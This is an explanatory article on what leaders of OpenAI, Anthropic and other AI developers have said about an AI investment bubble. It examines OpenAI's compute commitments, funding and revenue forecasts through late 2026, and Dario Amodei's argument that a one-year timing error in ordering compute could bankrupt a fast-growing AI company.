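# What OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers' leaders say about an AI bubble

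## What did Sam Altman mean when he said investors are overexcited about AI?

An AI bubble would be a period in which investors pay more for AI companies, and for the data centres that run AI, than later earnings can justify. Bubbles usually end in a crash, though the technology behind one may still be valuable. People arguing about bubbles often define the word differently. Edwards (2025), in *Sam Altman might be right*, uses a stricter definition, in which the assets in a classic bubble are worth close to nothing or will never be worth their price, like Dutch tulip bulbs at ten times a year's salary in 1637. Real sales would nearly rule out a bubble under that definition, but not under the looser one, because a company can have billions of dollars in sales and still be overpriced.

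Since August 2025 the heads of several AI companies have warned about overexcited investors or reckless spending, while signing contracts worth many times their revenue. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the rival Claude, train and run their models on compute (chips, data centres and electricity), which the industry often measures in gigawatts of power. Developers have little choice but to sign early, because data centres take years to build and the firms that make the parts sell their output far ahead. Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*, reports that Coherent, a maker of optical components, had basically sold out 2027 and was taking bookings for 2028. Micron, which makes memory chips, had buyers for more than 75% of its shipments in its 2027 financial year. So a developer that wants capacity in 2028 orders it in 2026, and sizes the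 order by guessing how many customers it will have. It turns customers away if it guesses too low, and may owe money for unused machines if it guesses too high.

Such an order is a compute commitment, a promise to buy or rent compute in future years. A developer can cancel some of these commitments but must pay for others even if it doesn't use the compute.

People usually compare the commitments with an annualized run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this is far higher than the revenue it booked over the past year. A JPMorgan note that Edwards quotes put OpenAI's run rate at about $13 billion in August 2025, up 30% from June. That implies a run rate of about $10 billion in June, so the company's revenue over the twelve months before August must have been well below $13 billion.

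A neocloud, such as CoreWeave, is a newer, smaller company that rents out AI chips, often ones it bought with borrowed money. The large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. A circular deal is one in which a supplier invests in an AI developer that then spends money on the supplier's products. Such deals make it hard to tell how much of the demand comes from outside the industry. In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia expected AI labs that it supports financially to provide roughly a quarter of its business the following year.

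### The dinner in August 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known of these warnings on Thursday, 14 August 2025, over dinner with ten reporters at a San Francisco restaurant. One of them, a Platformer columnist, described the evening in *My dinner with Altman*. OpenAI had invited the reporters and put the meal on the record, which is unusual for a chief executive. A week earlier, it had launched its GPT-5 models and cut off access to older ones, prompting the largest user backlash in the company's history. The columnist welcomed the openness but also called the evening damage control. The room was so loud that the columnist relied on handwritten notes, and published versions of the quotations differ slightly in wording but not in meaning.

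When asked whether investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, Altman said yes, and added that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. *Wall Street isn’t worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his reasoning: "When bubbles happen, smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth." His example was the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when investors were right that the internet was a very big deal but paid too much for internet companies. The Nasdaq stock index lost nearly 80% of its value between 2000 and 2002 (Shibu, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Thinks We’re in an AI Bubble*), and many of the companies went out of business.

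Altman pointed to excess among small startups. Some with three employees were raising hundreds of millions of dollars, at valuations he called "insane". Shibu cites data from PitchBook showing that American AI startups raised $104.3 billion in the first half of 2025, nearly as much as all American startups had raised in the whole of 2024.

Altman expected some of these investors to get "very burnt". "Someone is going to lose a phenomenal amount of money," he said, adding that nobody knew who and that many other people would make a phenomenal amount. PC Gamer quotes him as expecting a "huge net win" for the economy as a whole, though he said he might be wrong.

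At the same table he said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres "in the not very distant future". He predicted that economists would worry and call it reckless, and said OpenAI would carry on regardless. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) has the fullest version of his defence, which is that OpenAI "can spend $300 billion and sell $400 billion in services", and that without the data centres it would keep disappointing its customers. Demand for its API had doubled within 48 hours of the GPT-5 launch, and the company lacked the compute to keep up. He said most of the new capacity was for inference, which means running finished models for customers rather than training new ones. He said OpenAI already made a profit on inference and lost money overall because of training.

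Altman left open how to raise trillions, but he suspected that OpenAI could design a new kind of financial instrument to do it "that the world has not yet figured out".

Ars Technica's *Is the AI bubble about to pop?* noted that OpenAI was then negotiating a secondary share sale at a valuation of $500 billion, up from $300 billion in March. The money from a secondary sale goes to existing shareholders, but the price tends to be a reference point for what the company can ask for later. That valuation was about 38 times the $13 billion run rate.

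### What he claimed, and what the headlines made of it

Shibu's headline had Altman thinking "We're in an AI Bubble", and plenty of others were similar. That compresses at least three separate claims, which are about different things and need different evidence:

- Investors as a group are overexcited about AI. This is about prices.
- AI is the most important thing in a very long time. This is about the technology.
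- OpenAI will earn back what it spends on data centres. This is about one company's costs and sales.

These views are all compatible. Suppose a hundred startups each sell shares at a price that makes sense only if that startup ends up leading the market. Only a few can, so investors have collectively overpaid and most will lose money. The market may still be enormous, and the company that leads it may have been right to build every data centre it built. Something like this happened with the internet. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, was blunter than Altman in a podcast interview a month later, quoted by Fortune (2025). He expected AI to transform the economy and also thought there was a bubble that would lose many people a lot of money, and he called both "absolutely true at the same time".

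Consistency is a low bar, though, and the claim about OpenAI's spending was the least supported of the lot. The $400 billion in sales came with no date, and it was about thirty times the run rate of the time. The profit on inference leaves out the cost of training, which Altman said in the same conversation OpenAI would always be paying. (He added that the company could probably turn a profit and stay ahead if it had to.)

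The claims are also connected. OpenAI plans to spend trillions of dollars but has a run rate of $13 billion, so it needs outside money, which it has to raise from the investors Altman had just called overexcited. If those investors become more cautious, OpenAI would struggle to fund its plans even if every forecast about its customers is correct.

Critics questioned Altman's motive. A column excerpted in Briefly's *Suddenly, Silicon Valley Is Lowering AI Expectations* argues that Altman, after a rocky launch, was trying to present OpenAI as outside any bubble and among the companies that would survive one. Futurism's *Sorry to Burst Your Bubble* adds "But not OpenAI, of course" after repeating his line that someone will lose a phenomenal amount of money.

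The suspicion that Altman's warning was self-serving has some basis, though the warning could still be correct. Singling out three-person startups makes a company with real revenue look solid by comparison, and those startups compete with OpenAI for capital. But it was Futurism that exempted OpenAI. Altman said he did not know who would lose, which could include OpenAI. Talk of a bubble is also unlikely to help a share sale. Brady (2025), in *What CEOs are saying about the alleged AI bubble*, reports that the Nasdaq fell 1.46% on 19 August and that SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, fell 9.2% the next day. Brady attributes the fall to both Altman's remark and an MIT report that 95% of corporate AI experiments had failed, so it is unclear how much of it Altman caused.

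The people who disagreed with Altman had their own interests. Dan Ives, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, told Nolan that the market resembled 1996, not 1999, and had at least two or three good years left. Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, advised investors to stay fully invested in American shares.

### From investors to builders

By the end of 2025, the doubts extended to OpenAI itself. Semafor described Altman as getting "huffy" when a friendly investor asked how the company would pay for its commitments, which by then totaled $1.4 trillion. The same column said CoreWeave and Oracle, which both sell computing capacity, had together lost $400 billion in market value, or about 40%, since mid-October.

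In August 2025 Altman was worried about people who buy shares, but in 2026 he was worried about people who build data centres. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* dates his clearest statement to 1 September 2026. He said he was worried about the world's buildout plans but not OpenAI's, and that OpenAI would use all the compute it planned to build, "very profitably". Futurism had attributed this exemption for OpenAI to him a year earlier, and now he stated it himself. At other companies he saw the first signs of "unsustainable silliness", with new neoclouds promising gigantic amounts of compute for the following year without the revenue to support it or a buyer to take it.

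Altman thought the whole industry could suffer if the frenzy spread and caused economic trouble, according to a summary of his remarks in *Altman：算力需求再旺，也撑不起这样的疯狂扩张*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He did not claim that OpenAI would be unaffected.

Others in the business say similar things about neoclouds. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns neoclouds are undercapitalized as stranded compute risk grows* (2026) quotes Palihapitiya, an investor, calling them disorganized and poorly capitalized, in reply to Elon Musk's prediction of "stranded compute" in half-finished data centres. Palihapitiya owns sites with power connections, which data centre companies need, so he sees their finances up close but also has something to sell them. The accounts of the larger neoclouds show strain. Duprey reports a quarterly net loss of $709 million at CoreWeave and net debt of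 $4.43 billion at IREN. These figures don't quite test Altman's claim, because he was complaining about newcomers without buyers, and newcomers mostly don't publish accounts. CoreWeave and IREN have buyers under contract, and their investors were asking whether the firms could finance those contracts at a profit.

Altman next turned to the chip industry. At the end of October 2026 he met about 50 Samsung executives in South Korea. HardverFokusz.hu's *Sam Altman a Samsung vezetőivel tárgyalt* (2026) reports that they discussed the supply of memory chips for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. *Altman warnt Samsung vor doppelt gezählter KI-Nachfrage* (Dobler, 2026) then relayed a report that he had told Samsung managers some of the AI demand for memory was counted twice. On 16 November an interviewer asked him about the remark at an event held by the news outlet Semafor, and he explained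 it.

Altman said that for a long time there was basically one supplier of AI chips, and anyone who wanted to know how many chips the world needed could ask companies like OpenAI what they expected to buy. Now there are many suppliers, and many of them expect the same few buyers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to take most of what they make. Each orders from its own suppliers on that assumption. For example, if OpenAI needs 100 units and three chipmakers each plan to sell it 80, each chipmaker orders memory for 80. The memory maker then expands to meet orders for 240 units, 140 more than OpenAI needs. 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026) quotes him at greater length, in Chinese, as saying that OpenAI could not buy every vendor's full output and had no need to.

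The suppliers' public statements are consistent with this picture but do not prove it. Nvidia said in August that OpenAI had committed to substantial deployments of its equipment through 2030, which Duprey puts at about 12 gigawatts. Nvidia's competitor AMD, which sells to both OpenAI and Anthropic, expected its revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027. Both companies may be right, if the labs need that much from each. Outsiders cannot check, because they would need to know both the labs' total orders and the total that all suppliers expect from them. Altman is one of the few people who can see one side of that comparison. He is also negotiating supply, and a buyer gains from telling sellers that they have overestimated demand.

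But Altman said at the same event that overall demand and the data centre buildout were solid. This is slightly at odds with his fear in September about "what the world is doing as a whole". The most charitable reading is that he thinks the total buildout is about right but some of the builders will fail anyway.

In November 2026, the week Anthropic was about to list its shares, an interviewer asked Altman whether the listing would leave too little money for OpenAI. He said he wasn't worried, because over the past year there had been "way too much investor demand and not enough supply" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Heroes have flaws’*). In August 2025 he had treated excess enthusiasm as a reason for investors to be careful, but now he treated it as a reason to think OpenAI could raise what it needed.

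### Can scarcity end while OpenAI uses everything it ordered?

In early December 2026, on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Altman said that the shortage of computing capacity will ease because "the world has built a lot". Until then, scarcity had been a large part of OpenAI's case, and the argument at the dinner was that customers were waiting and OpenAI lacked the machines to serve them. If the shortage is ending, the September claim that OpenAI will use all of its planned compute very profitably may no longer hold.

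A shortage of chips eases when total supply meets demand at the going price, so one popular company can keep all its chips busy even while others sit idle. Altman came close to predicting this in September, when he described OpenAI's machines as full and the idle ones as belonging to neoclouds that never had a buyer.

The promise to use the compute "very profitably" is harder to keep. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI has signed a five-year contract at $3 per chip-hour, and a glut then pushes the market price down to $2. A rival that signs later pays $2 and can charge customers less. OpenAI must then match the rival's prices or lose customers, and if it matches them, it can run every chip around the clock and still lose money. It might avoid this loss if cheaper compute brings in so much new use that prices hold up, if its models are good enough to command a premium, or if enough of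 its contracts let it cancel or renegotiate. But each of these possibilities needs a separate argument beyond "we will use it all."

As of November, suppliers saw no sign of the shortage easing. Micron had warned that the memory shortage could last until 2028, HardverFokusz.hu reports, and told investors it had no "line of sight to when supply and demand balance". AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said demand exceeded supply. These statements seem to count against Altman's forecast, but they are the kind of evidence he had told Samsung to distrust, since a memory maker that receives the same order three times will report a shortage in good faith. Rental prices for installed chips would be a better test, because two suppliers cannot both count the same paying renter.

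## How does OpenAI expect to pay for its compute commitments?

In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's compute commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. OpenAI expected to end 2025 with annualized revenue just above $20 billion. The average yearly commitment was nearly nine times that revenue, which also had to cover salaries and other expenses.

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that OpenAI expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and a cash burn (cash spent beyond what it takes in) of $45 billion. That implies total spending of roughly $80 billion in 2026, less than half the annual average of $175 billion. If the $1.4 trillion still holds, most of it falls due later, when OpenAI expects to be much larger.

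Oracle and Microsoft have the largest contracts with a published price. In a January letter asking Altman whether OpenAI would seek a bailout, US senator Warren (2026) lists $300 billion of cloud computing from Oracle and $250 billion from Microsoft, which owns about 27% of OpenAI. She also lists at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia. That deal is circular, because Nvidia promised to invest $100 billion in OpenAI in stages. Amazon and CoreWeave rent more capacity to OpenAI, AMD sells it chips, and Broadcom helps it design its own. The announced amounts can't simply be added together, because an Nvidia chip in an Oracle data centre might count towards both deals.

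It is not public how much of this is binding. Warren asked Altman for the terms of each deal and the amount due within twelve months. Altman had said OpenAI was "looking at" commitments of $1.4 trillion, which is weaker than saying it had signed for them. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had suggested that the company could break even by "pulling back on investment" if it had to, and Warren asked whether she meant deals already made or only future ones. If Friar meant only future ones, pulling back would not reduce what OpenAI owes under contracts it has already signed. The suppliers seem to be counting on the money. 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data centre business depend on contracts with OpenAI for much of their future revenue.

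### The podcast and the backstop

Brad Gerstner, the friendly investor who made Altman "huffy", founded the investment firm Altimeter Capital and hosts the BG2 podcast. Ma (2025) reports that in an episode posted on 31 October 2025, Gerstner asked how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. "We're doing well more revenue than that," Altman replied. He then offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares and added "enough". Fortune (2025) reports that Altman also wished OpenAI were a public company so that his critics could bet against it.

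Gerstner and Altman could both have been right about the revenue. OpenAI booked roughly $13 billion in 2025, while its run rate passed $20 billion by the end of the year. But the commitments were about 108 times the first figure and 70 times the second, so neither answers Gerstner's question about how OpenAI would pay for them. Altman's offer to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares shows that investors wanted the shares that month, not how OpenAI would meet its commitments, and Altman himself had called investors overexcited in August.

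Friar gave a different answer at a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November. Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Agrees OpenAI Should Fail* reports that she was looking for "an ecosystem of banks [and] private equity" to fund the data centres, with a government backstop. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she said "Exactly."

A backstop here is a loan guarantee. If OpenAI borrowed money to buy chips and couldn't repay it, taxpayers would repay the lender. *Sam Altman says he doesn't want the government to bail out OpenAI* explains that lenders offer better terms on guaranteed loans, which would help OpenAI always have the newest chips. Without a guarantee, chips are risky collateral because newer ones may have made them much less valuable by the time a lender seizes them. Friar quickly walked the remark back.

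Altman followed with a post on X on 6 November, which CIOL (2025) quotes at length. He wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that "if we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail". He did support governments building and owning computing capacity for their own use. He also said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, which he considered a separate matter.

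Altman's denial covered only OpenAI's own data centres, and it may be entirely true. Ten days earlier, Warren notes, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI servers and data centres. It had also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of the grid equipment that data centres need. None of this is a bailout of OpenAI, but The Decoder (2025) argues that even industry-wide loans or guarantees would move risk onto the public, and that OpenAI would be among the main beneficiaries.

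### Altman's plan for the money

In the same post, Altman gave his fullest account of how OpenAI would pay. He expected its revenue run rate to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Going from $20 billion to $200 billion in five years requires growing about 58% a year. OpenAI had been growing much faster than that, so the forecast wasn't absurd, though growth usually slows as a company gets larger.

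OpenAI expected some of the revenue to come from its existing business customers, and some from consumer devices, robotics and scientific discovery, which were mostly still plans. It might also raise more equity or debt, or sell computing capacity to other companies as an "AI cloud".

Selling capacity is poor insurance against having ordered too much. OpenAI would have a lot to sell if demand for AI fell short of its forecasts, but other companies would probably have spare machines too, and the price would be low. If demand held up, OpenAI could sell at a good price but would want the machines itself. The exception is if OpenAI loses customers to a rival that is short of compute, because the rival might then rent what OpenAI can't use.

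Altman's reason for buying now was the shortage he had described at the August dinner. OpenAI was limiting how much customers could use and delaying features. He thought having too little compute was both a likelier and a more serious risk than having too much. The usage limits are decent evidence that a shortage was likelier, at least in late 2025. They don't show that it was more serious. A shortage costs OpenAI sales, but large enough bills for idle machines could ruin it. (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries more about the second risk.)

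### Does revenue follow compute?

Friar (2026) offered a more careful defence that January in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. OpenAI's compute grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, and revenue "followed the same curve", rising tenfold from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Briefly's *OpenAI is still figuring out how to make money* quotes her conclusion that more compute "would have led to faster customer adoption and monetization".

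The match is close. OpenAI had about $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt in 2023 and about $10.5 billion in 2025. But there are at least three ways to get it:

- OpenAI had more customers than it could serve, and each new data centre let it serve more of them. This is Friar's reading.
- Demand grew for other reasons, such as better models, and OpenAI bought compute to keep up.
- Investors gave OpenAI a great deal of money, which it spent on compute and also on research, staff and marketing, and all of these raised sales.

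All three probably happened to some extent. Only the first is a reason to buy compute far ahead of demand, and the figures for 2023 to 2025 aren't enough to distinguish its effect from that of the other two.

Even if Friar is right that more compute brings in more revenue, that revenue may not cover the cost of the compute. If each dollar spent on compute brings in 90 cents of sales, spending ten times as much brings in ten times the sales and ten times the loss. Her figures are also averages, but the decision to build depends on how much revenue the next gigawatt would bring in. OpenAI presumably served its keenest customers first, so the next gigawatt may go to people who would pay less, or to free users who see adverts.

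Later that month, Friar said that most organizations were barely using what AI could already do, Estrada (2026) reports in *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*. This is a reason to expect growth, but it fits poorly with her earlier point. It also suggests that customers' habits were holding revenue back, and a new data centre would do little to change them.

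Her other argument was that OpenAI limits its risk by committing capital in stages, each triggered by what she called "real demand signals" (Constellation Research, *OpenAI’s 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise*). But *OpenAI’s 2026 ‘focus’ is ‘practical adoption’* (Peters, 2026) quotes a passage in which she also says that securing compute takes commitments made years in advance, and that capacity sometimes runs ahead of use. These claims are in tension, because if OpenAI has to order capacity for 2029 in 2026, it must base the order on 2026 demand, before it can see what demand will be in 2029. Staging reduces the risk only to the extent that the contracts let OpenAI skip later stages, and their terms are private.

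### What happened to the $1.4 trillion

OpenAI has since given investors and suppliers different totals. Stan (2026) compares the two totals from 2026 in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The table shows the forecasts from around the time of each total.

| | November 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $1.4 trillion | about $600 billion | about $856 billion |
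| What it counts | compute commitments OpenAI was "looking at" | target for compute spending | spending on computing power and infrastructure |
| Years | about eight | to 2030 | 2026 to 2030 |
| Average per year | $175 billion | $120 billion, if it starts in 2026 | $171 billion |
| Revenue forecast | $200 billion in 2030 | more than $280 billion in 2030 | $350 billion in 2030; about $840 billion for 2026 to 2030 |
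| Cash burn forecast | over $140 billion, 2024 to 2029 | $25 billion in 2026 alone | $278 billion, 2026 to 2030 |

Nearly all of the fall from $1.4 trillion to $856 billion comes from counting fewer years, and the yearly average is almost the same. The February figure was a real cut in pace of roughly 30%, which lasted five months.

Stan warns that the February and July figures may not count the same things, since only the second mentions infrastructure. That probably explains part of the rise but not all of it, because *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) puts OpenAI's compute commitments alone at about $750 billion to the end of the decade, still well above $600 billion. The audiences also differed. In February OpenAI was calming investors worried about its spending, while the July presentation was for a computing deal. A company has an obvious reason to show investors the smaller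 number and a supplier the larger one.

The $280 billion revenue forecast from February must be for 2030 alone, because the older, lower forecasts that Warren lists already add up to $390 billion for 2026, 2027, 2028 and 2030. The similar figure of $278 billion in the July presentation is cash burn, not revenue. The $350 billion revenue forecast is also for 2030 alone, and 鲍 gives the total for 2026 to 2030 as about $840 billion.

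That total, from the July presentation, is less than the $856 billion for compute and infrastructure. OpenAI was planning to spend more on compute over five years than it would take in from all its customers, even if it met every sales target. It also has to cover its other costs, including staff.

The forecast for cash burn nevertheless fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan says this is because partners finance much of the construction. Warren cites a Financial Times estimate that the partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for OpenAI. This arrangement makes OpenAI's accounts look healthier but doesn't make the data centres cheaper. OpenAI repays the partners through rent over many years, and if it can't, the partners still owe their lenders.

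### Results up to early December 2026

OpenAI's short-term sales forecasts have held up fairly well. It did pass a run rate of $20 billion in 2025. It had expected 2026 revenue of $30 billion and now expects about $35 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion, up almost 50% from the second quarter and almost triple that of a year earlier.

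OpenAI's cost forecasts have been much less accurate. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported an expected loss of $17 billion for the year, "more than double" that of 2025. This seems to refer to cash burn, since OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and its accounting losses were far larger. The forecast rose to $25 billion in February and stood at $45 billion by December. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) adds that OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves more than $41 billion for the other three. It attributes the cash burn to compute purchases and hardware development, including a custom chip called Jalapeño and a consumer device.

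OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third (about $13.5 billion with stock-based pay included), but shrank from 150% to 109% of revenue. OpenAI can fairly call this progress, because a company whose sales grow faster than its losses may eventually make a profit. But revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the two quarters, so costs must have risen by about $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of sales. Some of that paid for future models and products, so one quarter doesn't settle whether growth will make OpenAI profitable. Comparing added costs with added revenue is still closer to the right test than Friar's curve, because it shows how much costs rise with each extra dollar of sales.

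*OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* (Rao, 2026) describes an attempt to reassure investors in October, when OpenAI told them that its annualized revenue had reached about $50 billion and that it was aiming for $70 billion by the end of the year. On 3 December the Wall Street Journal reported that this growth had stalled. Annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below the company's internal expectations, as Forlini (2026) relays in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. To reach the target, annualized revenue would have to grow by 40% in a month.

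Run rates are rough estimates, though, and this one is rougher than most. OpenAI reported a run rate of $50 billion at the end of the third quarter, but its revenue of $10 billion for that quarter works out to $40 billion a year. Fast growth in September might explain the difference, or the way OpenAI calculates the figure might. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, says the figure combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use the products over a year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

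The stall barely affects the forecast for 2026. A flat run rate of $50 billion gives about $12.5 billion a quarter, close to the nearly $13 billion that OpenAI expects for the fourth quarter. But OpenAI expects revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, and a flat run rate would produce less than half of that.

OpenAI replied that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly", that cybersecurity was opening new opportunities, and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. The doubling came before the stall, so it is weak evidence about October and November. Advertising has a run rate of about $3 billion, according to 박, or 6% of the total.

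### How large is the shortfall?

Warren estimates a gap of up to $300 billion between the $1.4 trillion and OpenAI's revenue. She assumes revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, which adds up to $1.1 trillion. The estimate is rough. It overstates the gap by leaving out revenue from 2026 and 2027 and any growth beyond $200 billion a year, but understates it by treating all revenue as available for compute.

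OpenAI's forecasts give another estimate of how much it must raise. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. If the July total of $278 billion still holds, that leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030. OpenAI had about $130 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, and will have at most $90 billion left by the start of 2028. It would then have to raise at least another $100 billion by the end of 2030, assuming customers spend as much as it forecasts.

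OpenAI has raised this kind of money before, including $122 billion in March 2026, but is now finding it harder to do so. Dina reports that OpenAI has cut its current funding round to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and has given investors more time to decide. The company has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Altman's offer to find Gerstner a buyer would be harder to keep now than in 2025.

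OpenAI's standing answer is that demand exceeds supply. In October 2025 Altman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* that it was "brutally difficult" to have enough infrastructure to meet demand. The evidence for this was good at the time but is weaker for late 2026. The Journal's sources, as 박 relays them, said that consumers and businesses had both increased their spending less than OpenAI expected, and they blamed the weak launch of GPT-6.2. OpenAI also cut its prices aggressively during 2026. A company with more paying customers than it can serve has little reason to do that unless its costs are falling or rivals are taking those customers away.

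Both can be true, because demand depends on the price. Someone with a free account or a flat monthly subscription pays nothing extra to ask another question, and will use as much compute as OpenAI allows. Usage limits show that people want more compute at that price, but to pay for the data centres, OpenAI needs people who want more at a price that covers the cost.

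## Why does Dario Amodei say a small timing error could ruin an AI company?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks an AI developer can be right about the technology and still go bankrupt, because it has to order compute before it knows when the revenue will arrive. He calls this a timing error. He made the argument at the New York Times's DealBook Summit on 3 December 2025, when the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked him whether AI was in a bubble.

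Amodei didn't answer yes or no. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he felt "really solid" about the technology but had concerns about the economics. He said that even if AI did everything its makers promised, a company that got the timing slightly wrong could be in serious trouble. "There are some players who are YOLOing," he added, meaning that they gamble recklessly (from "you only live once"). Sorkin pressed him for names, but he gave none. Most listeners would have thought of OpenAI.

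Amodei included Anthropic in his warning. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) quotes him saying that the whole industry faced a "real dilemma", and he said of his own company that "there's always a tail risk". But he had a reason to contrast Anthropic with its rivals. The Financial Times had just reported that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare a share listing, and a company about to sell shares gains from looking more careful than its main rival. He was also guessing about the rivals, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he had the impression some of them had "not written down the spreadsheet".

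### The dilemma, and a forecast that is one year late

A data centre takes one to two years to build, so Anthropic had to order its compute for 2027 in 2025 or 2026. At the time of the DealBook interview, its revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, and Amodei expected it to end 2025 at $8 billion to $10 billion. He didn't know whether 2026 would bring $20 billion or $50 billion. Anthropic would lose many customers to competitors if it ordered compute for $20 billion of sales and they wanted $50 billion, but it could go bankrupt if it ordered for $50 billion and sold only $20 billion. Amodei said Anthropic tried to buy an amount of compute it could still pay for in a 10th-percentile scenario, meaning revenue that it expects to beat nine times out of ten.

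Patel thought this caution didn't fit well with Amodei's other forecasts. Amodei expected AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, which would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so Patel asked why he didn't buy all the compute he could get. Amodei replied that he was much less sure how quickly the money would follow. An AI system might invent a cure for every disease, but companies would still have to manufacture the drugs and get regulators to approve them. The trillions might arrive one or two years after the technology, and he could "even stretch it to five years", though he doubted it.

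He then worked through an example. Anthropic began 2026 with annualized revenue of about $10 billion. If that kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. Suppose Anthropic trusted this forecast and ordered $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027. The table shows what happens if the forecast is wrong. Amodei gave the $800 billion case and mentioned the other two. The remaining figures follow from his assumptions.

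| What happens | Annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Annualized revenue, end of 2027 | Yearly shortfall against the compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth each year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | none |
| Growth falls slightly short | about $90 billion | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold growth each year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold growth, one year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

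In the $800 billion case, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". That case is a little unfair, because he assumed the company would spend all its expected revenue on compute. A company that ordered $600 billion of compute would have survived.

The one-year delay is a much better argument. When revenue grows tenfold a year, a company that is a year late has a tenth of the revenue it planned for. A company growing 20% a year would have 83% of it and could probably borrow the rest. So a delay that an ordinary company would easily survive can bankrupt one that grows like Anthropic, and ordering slightly less compute doesn't help much. In principle a lender could cover the gap for a year, but at that point nobody can tell whether the revenue is late or will never come, and the borrower has just missed its forecast by 90%.

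Amodei's answer was to plan for hundreds of billions of dollars rather than trillions, and to accept that Anthropic would sometimes turn customers away.

### Margins and business customers

Amodei calls the widening range of possible revenue a "cone", and said at DealBook that "how much buffer there is in that cone is basically determined by my margins." A simplified model he gave Patel shows why. A company pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion, and half to train new models, leaving a profit of $50 billion. Its revenue could fall by a third before it lost money. If it charged less and earned only $110 billion from the same compute, a 9% fall would wipe out the profit.

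Amodei claims that Anthropic has better margins than its rivals, and that its revenue is "less fickle" because it sells mainly to businesses. The second claim has held up so far, but customers' contracts do little to guarantee future revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use, and that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. So far, existing customers have mostly bought more. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times what they had spent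 a year earlier.

But customers who are billed by use also pay less when they use less. A bank that moves half its coding work to a cheaper rival halves its bill without cancelling anything. Anthropic has been offering large customers lower prices if they commit to minimum spending over several years. It is giving up some of one of Amodei's two buffers, its margin, to strengthen the other, the predictability of its revenue.

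### When is a circular deal dangerous?

Amodei also said at DealBook that Anthropic had done some circular deals, on a smaller scale than other companies, and that he saw nothing wrong with them in principle. A developer that wants a data centre can't pay for it up front, so the supplier puts in money at the start and the developer pays its share as revenue grows. He said the danger comes when a company stacks up so many deals that it has to say, "By 2027 or 2028 I need to make $200 billion a year".

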